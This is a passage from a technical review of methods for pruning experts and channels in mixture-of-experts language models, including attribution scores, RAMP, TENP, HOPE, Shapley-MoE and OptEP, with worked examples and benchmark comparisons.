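The worst result in each row comes from the method that doesn't follow the rule the model was trained with. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaling the surviving weights raises perplexity from 17.21 to 258,621.64, even though the same experts are active on every token. The derivations by Lasby et al. and Liu et al. both assume that gate weights sum to 1, so their formulas for the rerouting residual do not fit OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 exactly.

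Promoting a replacement to fill the gap helps OLMoE and Granite, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite does better with the places left empty and the old weights kept (17.21) than with replacements under its own rule (45.20).

The choice of experts matters even when the gate weights are correct. With the old weights kept and half of Granite-3.1-3B's experts switched off, choosing the experts by score gave a perplexity of 112.63, while three random choices gave between 11,428 and 93,759. Even with correct weights, the pruned model may be unusable. OLMoE lost its ability to solve GSM8K problems under every method that Cheng and colleagues tried.

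An implementation detail can also make a comparison between scores misleading. According to *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, the experiments for SHAPE, Zhang's 2026 method, set every output length to 1 when computing REAP. This reduces REAP to an average of router probabilities, which ignores the expert's output.

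## Neurons and channels inside experts

An expert is itself a small network, so an engineer can narrow it instead of deleting it. In most current models an expert computes

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each entry of the list inside the brackets is a neuron, which many papers call a channel. Deleting a channel removes one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The expert's input and output keep their size, so the router can still pick it, and every token that uses it needs less computation.

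The pruner has to decide how many channels each expert keeps and which ones. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attribution score to decide how many and a simpler score to decide which.

### Routing statistics against ablation

Ding and colleagues first tested whether they could identify important experts from the router's behaviour. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts in each of its 24 layers, they removed experts one at a time and recorded the change in loss. They then looked at the 50 experts with the highest gate weights and the 50 that processed the most tokens. Both rankings correlated only weakly with the change in loss. Removing some heavily used experts hardly raised the loss, and removing a few others lowered it.

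They conclude that the router sometimes picks experts that are noisy or even harmful. Redundancy between experts would explain the harmless deletions equally well. They chart the mismatch but give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much of a small fall in loss is noise.

The sizes of weights, activations and gradients did no better. Weights and activations grow with depth while gradients shrink, and the effect of ablating a layer follows neither trend. Ranking experts across the whole model by any of these sizes would therefore mostly sort them by depth.

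### One backward pass for a whole layer

Ablating all 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B took 130.10 GPU hours. Ding and colleagues replace ablation with the gradient-times-activation score, applied to an expert's whole output. If the layer's output is $y = \sum_e g_e z_e$, with gate weights $g_e$ and expert outputs $z_e$, removing expert $e$ changes $y$ by $-g_e z_e$. To first order the loss changes by

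$$\Delta L_e \approx -\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\Big)^{\!\top} g_e z_e = -\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_e}\Big)^{\!\top} z_e,$$

because $z_e$ affects $y$ only through the factor $g_e$. One backward pass gives the scores of all experts in the layer. The formula leaves out the rerouting residual, which is reasonable when the expert will stay in place with fewer channels.

Before the backward pass, Ding and colleagues scale the outputs of all experts in the layer by a common factor. They need this step because they measure the loss against the layer's own original output. The unpruned layer reproduces that output exactly, so the loss is at its minimum and, as they note in their conference slides, the gradient is zero. Without the scaling, every expert would score zero, like the units in the error-free network that Ancona and colleagues built.

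Suppose two experts contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and the loss is half the squared distance from 4. At full scale both scores are 0. If both contributions shrink by 10%, the output is 3.6 and the gradient is −0.4, so the scores are 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Deleting only the first expert would raise the loss by 4.5, and deleting only the second would raise it by 0.5. The scores therefore rank the experts correctly but understate the difference, giving a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A second-order estimate, which uses the curvature at full scale, gives exactly 4.5 and 0.5.

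On Qwen1.5-MoE, first-order scores correlated at 0.959 with the true ablation scores, and second-order scores correlated at 1.000. A squared-distance loss would produce a perfect second-order match because it has no higher-order terms. The 0.959 therefore probably shows how well the method predicts damage to the layer's output. The routing statistics were tested on a harder task, predicting the model's loss on text. Removing an expert also cannot lower a loss measured against the model's own output, so such a loss cannot identify harmful experts.

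Scoring all the experts of Qwen3-30B by attribution took 5.23 GPU hours, about a twenty-fifth of the time ablation took. On Qwen1.5-MoE, attribution took 1.54 hours and ablation took 21.77. The second-order version raised the pruned model's average on eight tests from 60.89 to 62.09 but made calibration about 17 times as long. If that factor applies to the 1.54 hours, the second-order version would take about 26 hours, longer than ablating every expert directly.

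### Important experts with few busy channels

Ding and colleagues then scored and ranked the channels within each expert by the size of their activations on the calibration text. In some experts, nearly 40% of the channels accounted for almost none of the total score, while in others the score was spread more evenly. When they removed all of an expert's channels and gradually restored them, the loss often fell rapidly after only a small fraction had returned, so even an important expert can need only a few of its channels.

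Their allocation method gives each expert a target for how much of its total channel score to keep. With an importance $\phi_e$ from the attribution step, the target is

$$\rho_e = \min(\alpha\,\phi_e,\ 1),$$

and the expert keeps the fewest channels whose scores add up to that share. The same $\alpha$ applies to all experts, and a binary search adjusts it until the total number of channels fits the budget. The method does this first to divide the budget among layers and then to divide each layer's budget among its experts.

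For example, suppose two experts have six channels each and share a budget of six channels. Expert P has importance 1 and channel scores 700, 200, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Expert Q has importance 0.8 and channel scores 20, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 14. At $\alpha = 0.88$, P must keep at least 88% of its total score, which takes two channels, and Q must keep at least 70.4%, which takes four.

| Way of sharing six channels | Kept by P | Kept by Q | Share of P's score | Share of Q's score |
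|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 3 | 3 | 94% | 55% |
| Six highest scores overall | 5 | 1 | 99% | 20% |
| Score coverage | 2 | 4 | 90% | 71% |

The more important expert ends up with fewer channels. Coverage compares each channel only with the rest of its own expert, so it also does not account for P's activations being much larger than Q's overall. This method assumes that activation size reflects importance within an expert but not between experts.

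The next table compares ways of dividing each layer's channels among its experts, with half of Qwen1.5-MoE's channels deleted. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Division of channels within a layer | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 61.5 | 34.2 |
| Equal share for every expert | 52.6 | 22.6 |
| By gate weight | 57.3 | 22.6 |
| Coverage, importance from raw loss | 45.7 | 12.2 |
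| Coverage, importance from router scores | 55.2 | 23.8 |
| Coverage, importance from attribution | 58.2 | 30.5 |

Coverage with attribution did best on both tests, but simply allocating the budget by gate weight came within a point of it on GSM8K, even though gate weight had correlated poorly with ablation loss. The raw loss did worst, possibly in part because a few very large values take most of the budget. Ding and colleagues take the square root of their importance scores for this reason. When they divided channels among layers without the square root, the average on eight tests fell from 58.27 to 52.40.

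Attribution worked poorly for choosing individual channels. Choosing them by activation size gave 58.2 on GSM8K, compared with 51.7 for gradient size, 46.3 for gradient times activation and 25.9 for weight size. Gradient times activation, which had worked for whole experts, scored about 12 points lower than activation size alone. In their slides, Ding and colleagues say that activation size suits the tasks they evaluated but that they have not validated it extensively.

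### What pruning and quantization each contributed

The main result is a version of Qwen3-30B that takes up 5.27 times less memory, made by deleting 25% of the channels and storing the remaining weights in 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization). Most of the reduction comes from quantization. Deleting the channels reduces the model from 61.06 to about 46.6 gigabytes, a factor of 1.3, and quantization then reduces it to 11.64 gigabytes, another factor of 4. Deleting half the channels without quantization leaves 32.07 gigabytes.

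| Test on Qwen3-30B | Intact | 25% deleted, 4 bits | 50% deleted, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 52.70 | 57.94 | 52.13 |
| MMLU | 77.80 | 73.04 | 61.27 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 92.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.6 | 51.0 | – |

The smaller model holds up well except on programming, but these scores do not isolate the effect of pruning. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a set of instructions and answers, which took 48 GPU hours for this model. They do not report scores for an intact model with the same fine-tuning, so the gain on ARC-Challenge may come from that training. They also calibrated the pruning on web text for the general tests and on mathematics or code for the others, so the scores in a pruned model's column come from several differently pruned models.

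A sweep on Qwen1.5-MoE gives some idea of how pruning and quantization interact. At 8 bits, raising the share of deleted channels from 15% to 45% lowered the average score on eight tests from 61.47 to 60.23. At 4 bits, the same change lowered it from 60.34 to 56.84, so the extra pruning did more damage at 4 bits. The sweep did not include an unpruned 4-bit model.

*Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured each step separately on the same model, without fine-tuning and with a different quantization method.

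| Version of Qwen1.5-MoE | Gigabytes on disk | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 26.7 | 43.4 |
| 4 bits only | 7.9 | 25.9 |
| Half of the channels deleted | 15.1 | 38.7 |
| Both | 5.0 | 26.9 |

Here quantization caused most of the loss, and pruning the quantized model did no further harm on average. In Lasby and colleagues' experiments, however, 4-bit storage lowered Qwen3-30B's score on a coding benchmark by less than a point. The damage from 4-bit storage evidently depends on the model and the quantization method, so neither result shows how much of the loss in Ding and colleagues' models is due to pruning.

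### Deleting channels or deleting experts

He, Zou and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison between the two kinds of pruning. They used the Fisher score, which squares the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight and averages over the calibration samples. They averaged these scores over the weights attached to a channel to score the channel, and combined them over all the weights of an expert to score the expert. They then removed half of Qwen1.5-MoE's expert weights, either by deleting whole experts or by deleting half the channels of every expert, calibrating on data that matched each kind of test. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% to 18.0% when they deleted experts, but only to 35.0% when they deleted channels. On HumanEval, the intact model scored 32.6, compared with 12.9 after deleting experts and 21.2 after deleting channels.

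Their explanation is that every expert holds some essential channels and many dispensable ones, so deleting an expert discards both. In one test, they switched off the 12 channels with the highest Fisher scores, out of more than a million. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 0.8% on GSM8K, but only from 59.3% to 53.4% on MMLU.

The Fisher score depends partly on activation size, because the gradient for a weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ equals the channel's activation multiplied by a gradient from later in the network. Channels with large activations therefore tend to get high Fisher scores. Across the 12 critical channels, the rank correlation between Fisher score and activation size was 0.91. This may help explain why plain activation size worked so well for Ding and colleagues.

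Pruning channels had a much smaller advantage over deleting whole experts on larger models. With half the expert weights deleted from Qwen3.5-35B, the best channel method averaged 75.8 over six reasoning tests, and deleting whole experts ranked by the same score averaged 75.2. Both beat the intact model's 70.8. He, Zou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes output habits that hide the model's abilities. Tests on which a model improves after losing half its experts may also measure answer format more than lost capacity.

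The benefit also depends on how much the engineer deletes. Ding and colleagues compared methods for pruning Qwen1.5-MoE at equal storage. With 13.3% deleted, the best expert-level method averaged 69.98 on six multiple-choice tests, while their channel method averaged 67.06. The channel method led by 62.98 to 57.72 with 50% deleted, and by 56.91 to 45.35 with 75% deleted.

### Ranking channels across experts

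In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, introduced routing-aware magnitude profiling (RAMP). It lets all the channels in a layer compete for the same budget, whichever expert they belong to. If channel $i$ has activation $a_i(t)$ on token $t$, its expert has gate weight $g(t)$, and $w_i$ is the channel's column of $W_{\text{down}}$, the score is

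$$I_i = \|w_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big[g(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2}.$$

This is Wanda's measurement applied to a channel instead of a single weight, and to the layer's output instead of one unit's output. Because the expert remains available, the router's choice in that layer does not change, and there is no residual to ignore. All scores are on the scale of the layer's output, so channels from different experts can be compared. Ding and colleagues set a separate coverage target for each expert because their activation scores do not share a scale across experts.

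RAMP scores depend strongly on the subject of the text. Zhou and colleagues compared the top-scoring 6.25% of channels in each layer of six models. Two samples of text from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of these channels, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. To prune a model for general use, they therefore scored channels on 128 texts from each of eleven domains. They combined the scores either by adding them up or by dividing each score by the layer's total for that domain and keeping the channel's highest share in any domain. The second method protects channels that matter mainly in one domain.

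The table gives the average over eleven tests of knowledge and text generation.

| Model and share kept | Intact | REAP (whole experts) | Fisher, best of two | RAMP, added up | RAMP, highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 50% | 78.45 | 60.77 | 29.37 | 52.66 | 40.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, 50% | 85.20 | – | 56.34 | 76.12 | 74.21 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.70 | 68.99 | – | 67.86 | 71.90 |

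REAP clearly performs best on Qwen3-30B at 50%, and one version of RAMP performs best on GLM-4.7-Flash at 75%, so ranking channels is not always better than deleting whole experts. The Fisher figures are a weak baseline because Zhou and colleagues calibrated RAMP on eleven domains but the Fisher scores only on GSM8K or a set of programming problems, and their Fisher baseline kept the same number of channels in every expert. He, Zou and colleagues had got better results by ranking all the model's channels together.

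The choice of calibration text mattered more than the choice of pruning score. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated RAMP on five text-generation domains instead of all eleven, the half-size Qwen3-30B improved from 4.0 to 66.8 on one programming benchmark and from 0.6 to 63.4 on HumanEval.

### Keeping some experts whole

*TENP* (trapezoidal expert neuron pruning; He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) keeps the most important experts intact and trims channels from the rest. It scores each expert by its gate weight times the length of its output vector, as REAP does, and multiplies this by Block Influence computed for that expert alone. The extra factor lowers the score of an expert that mostly repeats its input.

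Within the other experts, a channel's score is the length of its contribution measured along the direction of the expert's output. If $h_k$ is the contribution of channel $k$ and $h = \sum_k h_k$ is the expert's output, then

$$p_k = \frac{h_k \cdot h}{\|h\|}, \qquad \sum_k p_k = \|h\|.$$

The channels' scores add up to the length of the output, much like the conservation rule in LRP. They can also be negative. If three channels contribute 5, 0.5 and −1 to a single number, their scores are 5, 0.5 and −1. TENP deletes the −1 channel first, although deleting the 0.5 channel would change the output half as much. Hatefi and colleagues avoided this problem in image classifiers by first deleting the filters with relevance closest to zero. The projection score still did better than the plain length of each contribution. When He, Zhu and Xiong trimmed every expert of DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 60% of its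 channels, the projection score averaged 51.00 on four tests, against 48.65 for plain length.

With 60% of its expert weights kept, Qwen1.5-MoE pruned by TENP averaged 59.06 on five tests of mathematics, programming and science. The intact model averaged 61.16, and the model pruned by EASY-EP, the best expert-deletion method tested, averaged 48.02. The comparison did not include REAP. Expert deletion substantially changed how often the router picked the remaining experts, whereas TENP barely changed these frequencies.

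The "trapezoid" refers to keeping more whole experts in deeper layers, and on Qwen1.5-MoE this accounts for nearly all the benefit of keeping experts whole. Trimming every expert equally gave an average score of 55.88, and keeping the same number of whole experts in each layer gave 55.98. Shifting the whole experts toward deeper layers raised the average to 59.06. The gain came from mathematics and programming, with GSM8K rising from 51.1 to 58.3, while scores on multiple-choice science questions barely moved. This may explain why the result seems at odds with the studies of whole layers, which found deep layers the easiest to delete. Deleting those layers also hurt written solutions more than multiple-choice answers.

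TENP's lead over EASY-EP nearly disappeared on the larger Qwen3-Next-80B. With 60% of the expert weights kept, TENP averaged 87.50 and EASY-EP 87.12, while the intact model averaged 88.64. Even deleting experts at random gave an average of 78.34.

### Unequal widths and speed

Score coverage, RAMP and TENP all leave experts of different widths, which slows down software that processes numbers in fixed blocks. With half its channels deleted, Qwen3-30B produced 10.23 tokens per second when its experts had arbitrary widths and 14.21 when every width was a multiple of 128. Ding and colleagues therefore round each expert's width down to a multiple of 128, then give the spare blocks to the experts that lost the most in rounding.

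Zhou and colleagues also used blocks of 128. Deleting half the channels reduced their six models' memory use by 36% to 43%. The models processed prompts 17% to 39% faster, but on average they generated text no faster than before.

He, Zhu and Xiong measured how much narrowing experts adds to the gains from deleting them. Halving the number of experts in a Qwen model reduced its memory use from 32.95 to 18.55 gigabytes and raised its throughput by 41%. Halving the width of every expert reduced memory use to 16.37 gigabytes and raised throughput by 47%. Trimming every expert equally works with existing software, but full TENP requires changes to the serving software.

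## Choosing experts as a set

REAP, frequency and the other standard scores rate each expert as if the rest of its layer stayed in place. This assumption is roughly true when an engineer deletes one expert in ten. If the router picks eight experts per token and the engineer deletes a random tenth of the layer, about 43% of tokens lose no expert, 38% lose one and 19% lose two or more. If the engineer deletes a random half, nearly 97% of tokens lose two or more, and many of the experts the router would have picked instead are gone too.

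Test scores also differ more between pruning methods when more experts are deleted. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues pruned Qwen3.5-35B with five methods and averaged each pruned model's scores on eight general tests. With 10% of the experts deleted, all five averages were between 48.3 and 48.8, close to the intact model's 48.9. With 40% deleted, they ranged from 36.1 to 46.9.

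*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) goes further, arguing from ablations in three smaller models that pruning by routing statistics succeeds only because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts works there. Late layers are more sensitive to pruning. Ablating an expert in OLMoE's last expert layer moves the residual stream about 40 times as far as ablating one in an early layer.

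Trying every possible set of experts is practical only for models with few experts per layer, such as Mixtral, which has eight. *STUN* (2024) introduced an early method that avoids this search, and the number of forward passes it needs does not grow with the number of experts. The method took two hours on one graphics card for Snowflake Arctic, which has 480 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. Deleting experts and then individual weights removed 40% of the model with almost no loss in performance. Later methods score the set of experts as a whole.

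### Adding a cost for every pair

Tseng and colleagues call their method HOPE (higher-order pruning of experts). Let $P$ be the set of deleted experts, $T(x)$ the experts that the router originally picked for token $x$, and $R(x)$ the replacements. If we ignore the small change in the surviving experts' gate weights, the layer's output changes by

$$\sum_{j \in P \cap T(x)} g_j E_j \;-\; \sum_{i \in R(x)} g'_i E_i,$$

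where $g'_i$ is a replacement's new gate weight. The second sum is awkward because the replacements depend on $P$, which the pruner has yet to choose. However, every replacement had a lower router score than the experts it replaces, so the replacements' gate weights add up to no more than those of the deleted experts. If the longest expert output in the layer is $\rho$ times as long as the shortest, the squared length of the change is at most $(1+\rho)^2 Z(x)$, with

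$$Z(x) = \Big( \sum_{j \in P \cap T(x)} g_j \|E_j\| \Big)^2 .$$

The factor $(1+\rho)^2$ is the same for every choice of $P$, so the pruner can ignore it and minimise the average of $Z$. The bound is loose. If some outputs are three times as long as others, it allows an error of 16 times $Z$.

Expanding the square gives one term for each deleted expert and one for each pair of deleted experts that are active on the same token. Averaged over $N$ calibration tokens, these terms form a matrix:

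$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x:\; i,j \in T(x)} g_i\, g_j\, \|E_i\|\, \|E_j\| .$$

With $p_i = 1$ if expert $i$ goes and 0 if it stays, the average of $Z$ is

$$p^\top F p = \sum_i F_{ii}\,p_i + 2\sum_{i<j} F_{ij}\,p_i p_j ,$$

and the pruner looks for the $p$ that minimises this while deleting the required number of experts. The diagonal entries are each expert's average squared contribution. Using them alone gives almost the same ranking as REAP, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

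Suppose a layer has three experts and we must prune two. The experts' individual terms are $F_{11} = 1.0$, $F_{22} = 1.1$ and $F_{33} = 1.2$, and the pair terms are $F_{12} = 0.9$, $F_{13} = 0$ and $F_{23} = 0.1$.

| Experts deleted | Own terms | Pair term, counted twice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Pruning by individual scores deletes experts 1 and 2, the pair whose removal does the most damage. The joint objective instead leads to deleting experts 1 and 3, even though expert 3 has the highest individual score.

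The objective has the same form as the one for choosing layers jointly, except that its pair terms are never negative. The estimated damage from deleting two experts together is therefore never less than the sum of the estimates for deleting each alone.

To avoid trying every set, Tseng and colleagues let every $p_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, solve that easier problem with standard software, and delete the experts with the highest values. Nearly all values were close to 0 or 1, so rounding changed little. Solving takes about two seconds per layer, and the whole procedure takes about 7% longer than REAP. HOPE also needs about 10,000 prompts before its choices stabilize, compared with 8,000 for REAP.

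### Where HOPE gains and where it loses

Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with four single-expert scores (frequency, EAN, REAP and MAN) on Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.5-Air. They varied the pruning rate from 10% to 50% and calibrated on either coding instructions or records of a software agent at work. They tested the models on the eight general tests and on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 software-engineering tasks that the model works through as an agent. HOPE did best in 39% of the 54 conditions and came first or second in 67%, whereas REAP did best in 15%. With half the experts deleted, HOPE's average rank among the five methods was 1.58 and REAP's was 2.42.

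Average ranks count a tiny lead as much as a large one, even when HOPE beats REAP by only 40.64 to 40.58, as it did in one condition. The SWE-Bench Pro results, which give the percentage of tasks solved with half the experts deleted, are more informative.

| Model | Calibration text | Intact | HOPE | REAP | MAN | EAN | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Coding instructions | 41.8 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 34.1 |
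| Qwen3.5-35B | Agent records | 41.8 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Coding instructions | 50.2 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Agent records | 50.2 | 50.6 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 51.8 | 45.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Coding instructions | 28.7 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Agent records | 28.7 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |

HOPE beats REAP in every row, by 2.8 points on average and by up to 6.1. But on the largest model, EAN, which uses neither pair terms nor gate weights, beats HOPE both times. HOPE's worst result in any condition is in the third row, where it trails EAN by 4.5 points and even frequency does better.

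On the eight general tests at the same pruning rate, HOPE and REAP had identical average ranks and similar mean scores, 42.6 and 42.4. Losses on individual tests can still differ widely. After calibration on coding instructions, the half-size Qwen3.5-35B scored 48.0 on a programming test with HOPE and 28.5 with REAP, but on MMLU it scored 29.8 with HOPE and 50.2 with REAP.

The general tests also measure damage poorly in this study. The intact Qwen3.5-122B scored 26.7 on MMLU, barely above guessing, and 48.9 after HOPE deleted half its experts. Tseng and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off the model's long reasoning before it answered. I would therefore put more weight on SWE-Bench Pro, which provides fairly good evidence for HOPE over REAP but weaker evidence for HOPE over every single-expert score.

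Two half-size versions of Qwen3.5-122B, one pruned with HOPE and one with REAP, were trained further on a billion tokens of programming solutions written by the unpruned model. The gap between them narrowed, but the HOPE version stayed ahead.

HOPE treats each layer separately. Tseng and colleagues also tested a cross-layer version, with pair terms between experts in different layers and one budget for the whole model, but it did worse than the layer-by-layer version in 11 of 12 comparisons. With a quarter of its experts deleted, Qwen3.5-35B scored 27.3 on SWE-Bench Pro using the cross-layer version and 44.6 using the layer-by-layer version. The cross-layer version deleted many experts from the earliest layers. It relied on the assumption that an error made in one layer passes through all later layers unchanged, which is false whenever a later layer amplifies a small change.

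### What the pair terms measure

The pair terms come entirely from squaring the error. Without the square, the penalty for deleting a set of experts would be the average over tokens of $\sum_j g_j\|E_j\|$, where $j$ runs over the deleted experts. This is a sum of single-expert scores, so ranking experts by score would find the best set. Squaring makes one large error on a token worse than two errors half as large on different tokens. If two deleted experts each contribute an error of 1, the penalty is 4 when they are active on the same token and 2 when they are active on different tokens. Penalizing concentrated errors more heavily is reasonable, but it assumes that they harm the model more.

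The version that Tseng and colleagues tested also differs from the one they derived, because it divides each entry of $F$ by the number of tokens on which both experts are active instead of by $N$. This is meant to protect pairs of specialists that are rarely active together but contribute a lot when they are, much as REAP's averaging protects single specialists. However, minimising this version does not minimise the bound they proved.

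The change also weakens the link to the observation that motivated HOPE, which is that the router picks some pairs of experts together far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. After the division, a pair active together on ten tokens counts as much as a pair active together on a million if their outputs are equally strong. If each expert contributed about as much in every combination, $F_{ij}$ would be roughly the product of the two REAP scores. HOPE's objective would then be close to the square of the summed REAP scores, and ranking by REAP would nearly minimise it. HOPE's choices therefore differ from REAP's mainly because some experts contribute more, or less, when they are active together.

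$F$ is also limited because it multiplies the lengths of two outputs and ignores their directions. If two deleted experts are active on the same token, each with a gate-weighted output of length 1, their combined output has length 2 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions, but $F$ is the same in both cases.

| Directions of the two outputs | Squared length of what the layer loses | HOPE's cost |
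|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 | 4 |
| At right angles | 2 | 4 |
| Opposite | 0 | 4 |

Two experts that duplicate each other get the same penalty as two that cancel each other out, although deleting the second pair leaves the layer's output unchanged. The penalty uses lengths because it relies on the triangle inequality, which bounds the length of a sum by the sum of the lengths. Replacing $\|E_i\|\|E_j\|$ with the dot product $E_i \cdot E_j$ would recover the true length of the sum. The experiments did not test that variant, so they don't show how much ignoring direction hurts pruning.

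HOPE makes a different error on pairs of experts that are never active on the same token. Suppose experts 1 and 2 compute the same thing, and the router sends French tokens to the first and Spanish tokens to the second. If either is deleted, the router sends its tokens to the other, which handles them just as well. Because the two are never active together, $F_{12} = 0$, and HOPE adds no penalty for deleting both. The pair terms therefore completely miss the earlier problem of two units where either can be removed but not both.

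### Averaging over many possible sets

The Shapley value does account for this kind of backup, since it averages what a component adds over many different sets. *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to experts. Its method, Shapley-MoE, samples sets of experts at random and measures how much each expert adds to them. Sampling reduces the computation from exponential to quadratic. The method reduces it further by abandoning samples once the set becomes too small to give stable results, and by favouring sets that the router is likely to use.

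Deleting a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B with Shapley-MoE raised perplexity by 0.92, and the model kept just over 96.4% of its average accuracy on tests without worked examples. That is modest for this model, because replacing the same share of its experts with constant vectors lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, although the two results may come from different tests.

SHAPE (Zhang) restricts the idea to groups of experts that the router picks together. This matches how the model computes, because an expert never runs alone or with all the other experts in its layer.

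However, Shapley-MoE still gives each expert a single score and deletes the experts with the lowest scores. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* raises this objection, and the earlier example of four units with identical Shapley values shows why the objection matters.

### Keeping experts that differ

Another approach is to choose which experts to keep. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-30B into a dense model with 3.3 billion weights and no router. They kept 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, joined them side by side into one feed-forward network, and trained the result to reproduce the original model's predictions. Because each layer keeps only eight experts, including two that are nearly identical wastes a place that a different expert could fill.

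Their criterion combines a score $I_e$ for each expert, similar to REAP's, with the dot products of the experts' outputs:

$$K_{ij} = \sqrt{I_i I_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[E_i \cdot E_j\big], \qquad \text{choose } S \text{ to maximise } \log\det\!\big(K_S + \lambda I\big),$$

where $K_S$ is the part of the matrix that belongs to the kept experts and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Statisticians use the same rule, known as D-optimality, to choose informative sets of experiments. The determinant is large when the outputs are long and point in different directions. For two experts with equal scores, outputs of length 1 and a dot product of $c$, it is $1 - c^2$ if $\lambda$ is negligible. Outputs at right angles give 1 and identical outputs give 0.

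This criterion also gives 0 when two experts have opposite outputs. That is an error, because gate weights are never negative and so a router cannot use one expert to replace the other. The error may matter less for Kim and colleagues' purpose, since further training can flip the sign of an output.

The selection takes little computation. It starts with no experts and repeatedly adds the one that increases the determinant most. If the objective is suitably normalised, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value.

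Kim and colleagues proved that picking the top experts by individual score can leave an error in cases where the determinant criterion leaves none. In Qwen3-30B, the new criterion chose almost entirely different experts than frequency did. After training on 0.3 billion tokens, models built from the most frequently used experts averaged about 37% on five multiple-choice tests. The best model built with the individual scores reached 42.5%, and adding the diversity criterion raised this to 43.4%. Most of the improvement over frequency came from better individual scores, and less than a point from choosing the set jointly.

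After training on about 4 billion tokens, the diversity-based model reached 58.1%, while the frequency-based one reached 53.5%. The long run did not include a model selected by the individual scores alone, so it cannot show whether the benefit of diversity grows with training. All of these models score far below the original (79.7%) and below Qwen3-1.7B (66.6%), a conventionally trained model about half their size.

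Choosing carefully mattered less in models with fewer experts. The gap between the best and worst selection methods was 7.1 points for Qwen3-30B with 128 experts per layer, 4.3 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 64, and 1.6 for GPT-OSS-20B with 32. Larger pools of experts probably contain more near-copies, although the three models differ in other ways. The experiments did not directly test pruned models that keep their router, which can vary the mixture of experts from token to token.

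### Rebuilding the layer's output

OptEP, the method that Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues published in October 2026, takes directions and replacements into account together by comparing the pruned layer's output with the original. It gives each expert a selection variable $z_e$ between 0 and 1 and computes a smooth stand-in for the pruned layer, in which all experts contribute:

$$\tilde y(x; z) = \frac{\sum_e z_e\, a_e(x)\, E_e(x)}{\sum_e z_e\, a_e(x)},$$

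where $a_e(x)$ is the router's score for expert $e$. Starting from $z_e = 0.5$ for every expert, OptEP takes 50 gradient steps per layer to bring $\tilde y$ closer to the original output $y$, then keeps the experts with the largest $z_e$. When the loss is the squared distance, expert $e$ has a current value proportional to the average over tokens of

$$\frac{a_e}{\sum_j z_j a_j}\,(y - \tilde y)\cdot(E_e - \tilde y).$$

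The first bracket is the gap between the target and the mixture's current output, and the second is the direction the output moves when expert $e$ is given more weight. Suppose the target is (1, 1), expert A outputs (2, 0) and expert C outputs (0, 1), with equal router scores. When the mixture's output is (0.5, 0), the dot product is 0.75 for both experts. At (1, 0), A's value falls to 0, because the first number already matches the target, while C's rises to 1. A near-copy of A would lose its value in the same way. REAP would still score A higher than C, because A's output is twice as long.

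Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested OptEP on Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5-Air and Mixtral. They calibrated separately for mathematics and programming, using only the unpruned model's correct solutions. A weighted version gives more influence to tokens that use rarely picked experts. It beat or matched every earlier pruning method in 18 of 22 settings and trailed by at most half a point in the other four. The table shows the percentage of problems solved under the heaviest pruning they tried, for the three models whose routers choose among 128 experts per layer. The last column shows results after a second step, which adjusts the weights of the remaining experts to bring each layer's output closer to the original.

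| Model and task | Experts kept of 128 | Intact | REAP | OptEP | OptEP with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 32 | 96.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, programming | 48 | 60.6 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 |
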